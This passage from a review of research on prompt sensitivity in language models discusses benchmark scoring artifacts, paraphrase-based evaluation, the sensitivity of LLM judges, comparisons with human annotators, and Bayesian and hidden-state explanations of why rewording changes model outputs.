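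In the typo experiment, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key typos at high reasoning effort, compared with 9.3 without reasoning. Reasoning halved the loss on a test of physical common sense but almost quadrupled it on a story-completion test. The overall gap could be partly due to chance, since each benchmark had only 100 questions, but there is no sign that reasoning removed the model's sensitivity to typos.

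One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the prompt contains everything the model needs but takes several steps to interpret. Working out that "Bob is behind Amy" puts Amy in front is one such step. Reasoning can help much less when the model has misread the input. Kelly and colleagues found a similar divide within a single model. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its 16-out-of-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

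## Checks on scoring, random variation and human readers

Benchmarks use scoring rules to grade a model's answers, and some rules give different scores to equally good answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such rules produce much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. On their account, models often give the right answer under every wording, but the scoring software marks some of those answers wrong.

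Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. Four of the models were open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial, including GPT-4o-mini. Five of the benchmarks had a conventional scoring rule, which either compared the log probabilities of the answer options or matched the text of the answer. They compared these rules with an LLM judge, a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the response as input and outputs whether the response matches the reference answer. Their main judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

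### Correct answers marked wrong

NarrativeQA, one of the six benchmarks, asks questions about stories and scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word of two matches, so $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 0.5. If another template leads the model to write "50 years", the score doubles to 1 even though the answer is the same.

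Multiple-choice scoring can fail much as it did with Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural first word is "I" rather than an option label.

The largest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

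On MATH, a set of competition problems, conventional software that checks whether two expressions are algebraically equivalent gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the judge doesn't have to be a language model. Results were also stable for an older model, so the stability isn't due to newer models. Under the judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues found their widest spreads in the Llama-2 family, so scoring may have inflated some of those as well.

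Rankings became more stable too, though not everywhere. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Log-probability scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA, the order of the models still depends partly on the template. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, probably because they are far enough ahead of the others that no template changes their place.

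To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the students' marks also count against the strong version of the argument, because only 73% of questions received the same mark under all twelve templates, and on GPQA only 52% did. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, but it also means that more than a quarter of the questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even when people did the scoring. Some of this variation arose because the MATH templates changed the solved examples as well as the wording, but that doesn't explain the result on GPQA. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average scores, but individual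 answers still varied considerably.

### Several phrasings of each answer

The wording of the answer options can matter as much as the wording of the question. A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer, but a benchmark usually scores only the wording its author chose. For example, a model trained mostly on Brazilian text may give *ônibus* ("bus") a higher probability than *autocarro*, the word used in Portugal, and lose points on a benchmark written there.

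To measure this, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models from scratch on the same material in different words. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens of English, and another set of the same sizes on a Spanish translation of the same documents. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter English model on text they had translated into Spanish and back. Since the documents were the same, a large difference in score between two such models should come mostly from phrasing.

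Their scoring method, ParaEval, gives each answer option $a_i$ up to five paraphrases and keeps the most probable version:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \max_j \; \log P\!\left(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th phrasing of option $i$. Suppose the right answer to a geology question reads "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" and has a log probability of −14, and a wrong option has −9. Standard scoring marks the model wrong. ParaEval marks it right if "Streak test", a paraphrase of the right answer, has a log probability of −6 and the wrong option's best paraphrase has −8.

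On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, the ordinary English model scored 4.4 points higher than the one trained on back-translated text under standard scoring, but 1.3 points lower under ParaEval. ParaEval also reduced the gap between them on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, from 2.3 points to 0.1. On MMLU, it reduced the gaps between English and Spanish models from 2.7 to 3.8 points down to about half a point.

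ParaEval can also lower scores. The 1-billion-parameter English model's ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%, because some wrong options had been easy to rule out only when badly phrased. In a separate test, replacing just the correct answer with its best paraphrase raised this model's accuracy by about 8 points, while paraphrasing just the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Both figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary phrasing, since the paraphrased side is tried in several wordings and the other in only one.

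The argument depends on the models knowing the same things, but machine translation loses some information. A gap of 4.4 points also remained on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, after Janeiro and colleagues added alternative reference answers. More fundamentally, ParaEval measures whether a model knows a fact in at least one wording. Janeiro and colleagues therefore chose the maximum score over the average, which would have measured robustness to phrasing. A model can do well on ParaEval and still be highly sensitive to wording. The method does show that a low score under one phrasing is poor evidence of missing knowledge.

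### Two ways of reading one model

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) found that these problems can persist even when a model reliably answers in the expected form. Qwen3-8B was asked whether a product was "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a shopping query, using ten wordings of the instruction. Choi tested the model before and after fine-tuning with either of two instructions. In free generation, the model wrote its answer, and in forced choice, the software picked the label with the higher log probability.

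| Standard deviation of accuracy across wordings | Before fine-tuning | After, instruction 1 | After, instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 points | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 points | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to the prompt under free generation, while sensitivity fell slightly or stayed the same under forced choice. Invalid answers can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, and average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods.

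Near-ties are one plausible cause. Free generation picks the most probable first token, while forced choice multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a label. If "Relevant" has a probability of 0.49 and "Ir" has 0.51, the model starts writing "Irrelevant". But if "relevant" follows "Ir" with a probability of 0.95, the whole label has a probability of 0.51 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48, and forced choice selects "Relevant".

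The differences are small, at most half a point, and Choi computed confidence intervals only for the study's main ranking experiment. Each fine-tuned model also did best on the instruction it had trained with, and including that instruction among the ten test wordings widened the spread. The table is weak evidence about fine-tuning in either direction, but it is better evidence that a conclusion about a small change in sensitivity needs to hold under more than one scoring method.

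### Sensitivity in the judge

Replacing a rigid scoring rule with an LLM judge adds a second model that may also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), written partly in reply to Hua and colleagues, measured this sensitivity in 25 judges. Each judge received the same item under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and the study compared the verdicts. The items came from four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

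Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on every task by more than chance variation in the verdicts would explain. The average reduction was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for facts, 4.5 for preferred responses and 3.4 for relevance. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and after allowing for this, only the reductions for coherence and facts were clearly above the 2-point threshold that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful in practice.

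The coherence figure depends heavily on the five-point scale, on which a judge can easily move from 3 to 4. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" lowered the loss to 7.4 points. There was also no independent check that the paired instructions required the same judgement, so a few of the changes may be reasonable.

These results weaken Hua and colleagues' conclusion less than one might expect. Their judge received the reference answer and always had the same instructions. Its task, such as recognising that "Fifty years" matches "50 years", was much easier than rating a summary. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the averages hardly changed. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them.

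Leniency is a separate risk. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A true accuracy $a$ then appears as

$$a' = a + (1-a)f,$$

and the difference between two templates shrinks to $(1-f)$ times its true size. If $f$ is 0.5, true accuracies of 80% and 60% appear as 90% and 80%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier research on thirteen judges that found a general tendency towards leniency, so a small spread under an unchecked judge proves little.

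However, the judge's leniency cannot explain the Gemma-2 result. To shrink the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5, the judge would have had to accept about 98% of wrong answers, and Gemma-2 would then have scored close to 100% instead of 90%. The students' marks also agreed almost perfectly with the judge's on that benchmark. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA (kappa 0.67), but the students agreed with each other only about as well (0.69).

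### Repeated runs as a noise floor

An experimenter can separate the effect of wording from chance by running the identical prompt twice and measuring how often the answers differ. This rate is the noise floor, and only disagreement above it counts as an effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent every item to each judge four times, twice with each instruction, and calculated the difference between the rate of agreement under the same instruction and the rate under different instructions.

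Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two wordings. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs with the same wording agree, averaged over both wordings, with probability $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$. The difference is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k^2 + q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The measure is zero if the wording has no effect on the probabilities, however random the verdicts are. A judge that always returns "yes" for one wording and "no" for the other gets −1, the largest possible effect.

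The correction also makes a noisy judge look more stable than it is, because random variation leaves less agreement for a rewording to reduce. For example, if a judge answers "yes" 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other, its usual verdict has flipped, but the formula gives only −0.16.

When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to rate coherence, its ratings agreed 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 points. When they ran it through an agent harness, software that lets a model work as an agent, which sent it the items in batches of fifty, agreement fell to 68.4% on identical prompts and 56.0% when the wording changed. The drop was only 12.4 points, even though its ratings had become less reliable on both measures. They therefore don't interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below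 90%, which ruled out 11 of their 98 measurements.

The effect of changing a prompt is easy to see when repeated runs of the same prompt give almost identical output. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of statistics on gene activity and asked each for a ranked list of 20 genes. Each model returned almost identical lists over ten runs of one prompt. Riasat then compared the lists from two versions of the request using the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (about 17 genes in common), 0.08 for Gemini (about three) and 1.00 for Claude (all 20).

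Repeating the prompts ruled out chance as the explanation for Gemini's result, but the two versions may have differed in meaning. Riasat acknowledges that one emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size. A gene can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so a careful analyst might also have returned different lists.

Claude's perfect consistency is not a reason to trust its answers either, because in another of Riasat's ranking tasks it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

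### The same changes shown to people

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can shift people's answers. If people react to a rewording as a model does, the instructions may leave room for interpretation. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions. The tasks, both partly subjective, were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion it expressed.

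Ten people answered each item under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times. Li and colleagues compared the distribution of answers under each altered prompt with that under the original. For the models, the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over all five. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For people, the table gives the result of a significance test at the 5% level.

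| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people | Emotion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | changed | 0.27 | no clear change | 0.21 |
| Labels in capitals | no clear change | 0.25 | no clear change | 0.15 |
| Typo in the labels | no clear change | 0.23 | changed | 0.25 |
| Different labels | changed | 0.33 and 0.47 | changed | 0.42 |
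| Definitions added | changed | 0.27 | no clear change | 0.11 |
| Request for a confidence score | changed | 0.35 | no clear change | 0.16 |
| Appeal to be careful | no clear change | 0.09 | changed | 0.07 |
| Conjunction changed | no clear change | 0.06 | no clear change | 0.03 |

Capital letters changed the models' answers in both tasks but had no clear effect on people's answers in either. Reordering the emotion labels and misspelling the offensiveness labels also affected only the models. The appeal to be careful changed people's answers in the emotion task but barely affected the models. New sets of labels changed the answers of both people and models, as they should, because a different set of allowed answers makes a different task.

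The table gives divergences only for the models because the human figures are hard to interpret. People averaged 0.32, more than the models' 0.22, but their figure was about the same for almost every change to the prompt. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small number of human answers, since two groups of ten people will differ even under identical instructions. A second group given the original prompt would have provided a measure of this random variation.

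Small samples can also hide real effects, so "no clear change" doesn't mean people were immune. Eighteen tests at the 5% level should also produce about one false alarm. The weakest significant results are for label order, the confidence score and the appeal to be careful. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reordered labels affect people less than models, which fits the overall pattern, but each of those changes had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks.

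Ambiguity in the texts explains some of the sensitivity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares texts that human coders labelled unanimously with texts on which they disagreed. A model's labels generally differed more between prompts when the coders had disagreed, though the pattern varied between models. If a model only slightly favours one label for a borderline text, a small change in the prompt's wording may lead it to choose another, as it might for a person.

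An unstable label on a borderline text may be excusable, but it still isn't safe to use. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an annotation task in which restructuring the prompt's clauses shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not significant. A researcher who had used only one of those prompts would have reported a finding that depended on the prompt's grammar. Survey designers treat the same effect in people as measurement error and test several wordings in advance.

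Calling sensitivity a defect is therefore easiest to justify when a question has a single correct answer, because a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, regardless of how people would respond. It is also easier to justify on a subjective task when a change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as capitalization, alters the model's answers but leaves people's answers roughly the same. If people's answers change too, it is often more useful to fix the instructions than the model.

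### Rewordings that should change the answer

A model can also react too little to a change of wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end with "to shave him". About half of 374 people rated the originals and the rest rated the altered versions, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

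People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 for the original to 0.48 for the altered version, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, the average rating shifted by 2.20 points among people and by 0.42 for the model. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the altered ones.

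This drop occurred because people changed their ratings after a small rewording, for good reason, while the model's ratings mostly stayed the same. It can sometimes be mistaken for prompt sensitivity because the rewording was so small. The model may have responded to a familiar scenario and missed the altered word. It may even have treated "shave" as a misspelling of "shame", despite instructions that surprising words were not errors.

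Fine-tuning on human answers didn't reduce prompt sensitivity. The ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by 1.25 points on average, compared with 1.18 for the original Llama model.

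## Mathematical explanations of why wording changes the output

A model can react too much or too little to a change of wording, and probability theory offers one standard for how much it should react. A prompt is evidence about the kind of text it belongs to, and a model trained to predict text should use all of that evidence, including clues the user didn't mean to give.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

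*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. One of the paper's prompts contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". Short biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned this pattern can infer that a nationality comes next and answer "Polish", even though it was never trained on the task of naming nationalities.

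Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for whatever the sentences of a document have in common, such as being part of a short biography. An ideal predictor doesn't settle on one concept. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

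The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each concept's weight is how common the concept is in the training data multiplied by how probable this exact prompt would be under it, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt shows a film review followed by a short cue, and only two tasks are plausible: naming the review's sentiment or continuing the review. Before the cue, they are equally likely. Cue A appears three times as often with the first task as with the second, while cue B appears equally often with both. The probability that the task is to name the sentiment is then

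$$\frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75 \text{ with cue A}, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5 \text{ with cue B.}$$

If the next word is "positive" with probability 0.9 in the first task and 0.1 in the second, its overall probability is 0.70 with cue A and 0.50 with cue B. A user might consider the cues synonyms, but a model that treated them alike would be worse at predicting the text it was trained on. Some prompt sensitivity therefore results from correct inference from an ambiguous prompt.

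This sensitivity should fade as the prompt becomes clearer. If the prompt includes three solved examples, each favouring the sentiment task by 4 to 1, the odds become 3 × 4³ = 192 to 1 with cue A (a probability of 0.995) and 64 to 1 with cue B (0.985). The gap between the cues shrinks from 25 percentage points to about one. This fits what Pecher and colleagues found with clear instructions and solved examples. Adding calibration to the examples helped only a little more, which suggests that calibration and examples address the same uncertainty.

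Examples in a prompt help only if they distinguish the intended task from other possible tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which examples that fitted both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number" cut accuracy on the even-number task from 94% to 0%.

"Correct" here means correct for the training data. The starting probabilities reflect how often each kind of text occurs in that data, which can differ greatly from how often users want each task. For example, someone who pastes a review into a chatbot rarely wants the model to continue it. Further training can shift these probabilities, so sensitivity may not be permanent even when it results from correct inference.

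Xie and colleagues also asked whether the right concept still wins when the prompt looks unlike ordinary text. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that, as the number of examples grows, the predictions become as good as possible if each example carries enough evidence:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

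Here $\theta^*$ is the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ is any rival, and $k$ is the number of tokens in an example. Each KL term measures how well one token distinguishes the two concepts. The terms on the right cover the errors from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. The separator error grows if the separator is much more typical of some concepts than others. A new separator can therefore be misleading evidence, which is a possible reason why the formatting changes that Sclar and colleagues made could matter. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet.

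The proof assumes that a simple random process, a hidden Markov model, generates every document, and that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, much as in GPT-3. However, the order test used a four-layer transformer that reached only 60% accuracy even with 64 long examples, compared with 85% for a sixteen-layer one. Much of the order effect may therefore have occurred because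 the smaller model had learned the distribution poorly.

### Departures from correct inference

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates a model's error into two parts. One is the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have, which shrinks as the prompt becomes clearer or supplies more evidence. The other, the Bayes gap, is the difference between the actual model and the ideal predictor, so it reflects a defect in the model. Rewording a prompt can change the answer through either part.

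Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for such a defect using data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and then generates flips 51 to 99 itself. Its prediction for flip 100, averaged over many such runs, should equal its original prediction for flip 51, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the two differ, the model is changing its prediction without evidence.

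Most of the models, which included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT, passed when they generated 25 flips after seeing 50. Failures were more common when they generated 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3, perhaps because of their instruction tuning. Both also failed on an artificial medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

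The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they appear. As Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. The test also rules out only predictors that treat the flips as interchangeable, and a model trained on ordinary documents, where order matters, can reasonably be sensitive to order.

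The transformer's design does not make it ignore the order of examples. Lu and colleagues found large swings in accuracy when they reordered independent examples, and these swings are hard to defend as correct inference.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, ran a more direct test on newer models. Each prompt listed numbers scattered around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, and most also described that mean in a sentence, for example as coming from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The model had to predict the next number. The ideal prediction is

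$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c + n}$$

where $m$ is the mean in the description, $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $n$ listed numbers, and $c$ is how many listed numbers the description is worth. A description with standard deviation $\tau$ has $c = (60/\tau)^2$, which is 4 in this example. If the listed numbers are 548 and 431, their average is 489.5 and the ideal prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/6, or about 503.

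Without reasoning, every model underused very precise descriptions. With a standard deviation of 10, the description is worth 36 numbers in theory and 34.6 by the study's measure, but no model got even a third of that value. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the ideal. When the prompt included a 10% chance that the description was wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 accounted for this correctly, but only with reasoning.

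Nguyen and colleagues then reworded the description for models running without reasoning. The table shows the weight each model put on the description when the prompt listed one number and the description was worth as much as one number, so the ideal weight is 0.50.

| Wording of the description | Gemma 4 12B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
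| "About" the mean, "give or take" the deviation | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Mean ± deviation | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| An earlier estimate with a standard error | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

If the description gives 510 and the listed number is 548, the ideal prediction is 529. Gemma 4 12B would predict roughly 535 with the first wording and 510 with any of the others.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the informal wordings don't specify an exact distribution, so some difference could be legitimate. But "give or take" made Gemma rely on the description much more and gpt-oss-20b much less. If the phrase were real evidence of how far to trust the description, one would expect both models to move in the same direction. Most of this variation is probably a Bayes gap. The wording test didn't include reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would close the gap.

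### A bound on the change in log probability

The Bayesian account describes what a predictor should compute, but not how two wordings produce different numbers inside a network. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the network itself. They take the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer and treat the rest of the network as a function that turns it into the log probability of one chosen next token $y$, usually the letter of the correct answer:

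$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$, which differ by $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)$ describes how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves away from $\mathbf{h}_0$ in each direction. A first-order Taylor expansion uses it to approximate the change as if the function were a straight slope:

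$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0) = \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)^\top \Delta\mathbf{h} + \text{remainder}$$

If the two states are close enough, the remainder is negligible. The other term is a dot product, which equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so

$$|f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

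The change in log probability is at most the size of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, using the twelve templates of Zhuo and colleagues and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across these layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still tended to rise, as it did in all the other models.

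If the gradient is 0.05, a distance of 70 gives a bound of 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. The probability of the correct letter could then fall by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, from 0.9 to less than 0.03.

Liu and Chu trained an image classifier and found that its middle layers brought images of the same class closer together. They argue that language models lack this clustering and push prompts with the same meaning apart. As a result, a model has to learn each wording separately during training, and may learn some better than others.

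They also tested whether the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity. Partway through processing one prompt, they replaced the hidden state with the one from a reworded version, which set the distance at that layer to zero, and then let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probabilities under the two prompts differed by 2.49 on average without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters. The same pattern held in all eleven models.

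### Weaknesses in the argument

The actual change can be much smaller than the upper bound because it depends on the angle between the gradient and the difference in hidden states, which the bound leaves out. In LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. At that angle, the bound of 3.5 in the example corresponds to a change of only 0.05, or about 5% in probability. Differences between real prompts aren't random, but two hidden states can be far apart without much effect on the answer.

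In an appendix to the paper, Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with a random digit as the chosen token instead of an answer letter. The bound was higher than for the letters, but the actual change in log probability was much smaller. They also report that within each series of models, a higher average bound goes with a higher PSS, the question-by-question measure of sensitivity, but each series has only two or three models.

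The replacement experiment is their best reply to this objection, but it shows less than they conclude. If they had replaced everything the later layers use, the rest of the computation would have been identical and the difference exactly zero. A difference of 0.73 remained, so the later layers must still have had access to parts of the original prompt. More importantly, copying one prompt's internal state into another's run should make the outputs more alike under almost any theory of how the network works. To show that distance itself matters, they would also need to move the hidden state the same distance in other directions and compare the effects.

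The straight-line approximation is also doubtful at a distance of 70. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.9, rewording can raise it by a factor of 1.11 at most, yet the approximation allows a factor of 33 in either direction. An exact version of the inequality uses the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states, but Liu and Chu used only the gradient at one end. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

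The comparison with the image classifier is also a problem because Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. They don't describe doing this for the language models, and a distance of 70 would be impossible if they had. Hidden states in transformers tend to get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the running total. Two vectors at a 40-degree angle are about 7 units apart if each has length 10, and about 68 units apart if each has length 100. Distances can therefore grow even when the angle between the vectors stays the same.

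In several GPT-2 and Pythia models in the appendices, the distance suddenly dropped at certain layers while the gradient suddenly rose, as would happen if the hidden-state vectors had become shorter. But rescaling the hidden states changes the distance and the gradient by opposite factors and leaves their product the same, so the rising bound must also have another cause.

The distances may grow partly because several of the templates end with the same word, "Answer:". If the distances are measured at the last token, whose hidden state yields the prediction, they start at zero for those pairs and can only grow as the network brings in the rest of the prompt. Whether a distance of 70 is large also depends on how far apart prompts with different meanings are, which the analysis doesn't include.

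Another problem is that at least four of the twelve templates end right after the answer options, without "Answer:" or a request for a letter. As with the minimal prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested, a letter may then be an unlikely next token even if the model can identify the correct answer. If so, the model would be inferring correctly from a different cue. These endings may also help explain why, in nearly all the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct letter's raw score than the question did.

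The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters. The measurements show that small models represent different wordings differently, but they don't show that larger models must do the same or that these differences make a model's answers unreliable.

### Splitting an answer into interactions

A single distance can't show which parts of a question a model handles differently after a rewording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tried to find out by hiding words. Their score for an answer is the log odds of the correct token:

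$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They replaced words in the question and the answer options with a mask, in every possible combination, and recorded the score each time. The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in the set are visible:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

Here $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible. For example, "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. If the score for "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible, and 2.0 with both visible, then the interaction between the two words is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. This is how much the idiom contributes beyond its separate words.

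Adding up the effects reproduces the model's score exactly for every combination of hidden words. This would be true of any function, because $n$ words give $2^n$ scores and there are just as many effects and baseline terms to fit them. The evidence that the method captures something about the model is that the largest 3–5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

In one example, Qin and colleagues asked a model "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. When they put "Answers" and "Answer" in the template in capitals, the model's answer changed from dogs to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model apparently still connected the question with laying eggs but no longer used the negation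 to favour dogs, which would explain why it chose an animal that does lay eggs.

In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined individually, 60–80% of the important interactions reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half even though the answer stayed the same. The answer can stay the same because different effects can add up to the same total. Suppose three interactions contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 under one template and −0.4, 1.9 and 0.5 under another. Both sets add up to 2.0, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.88 under either template.

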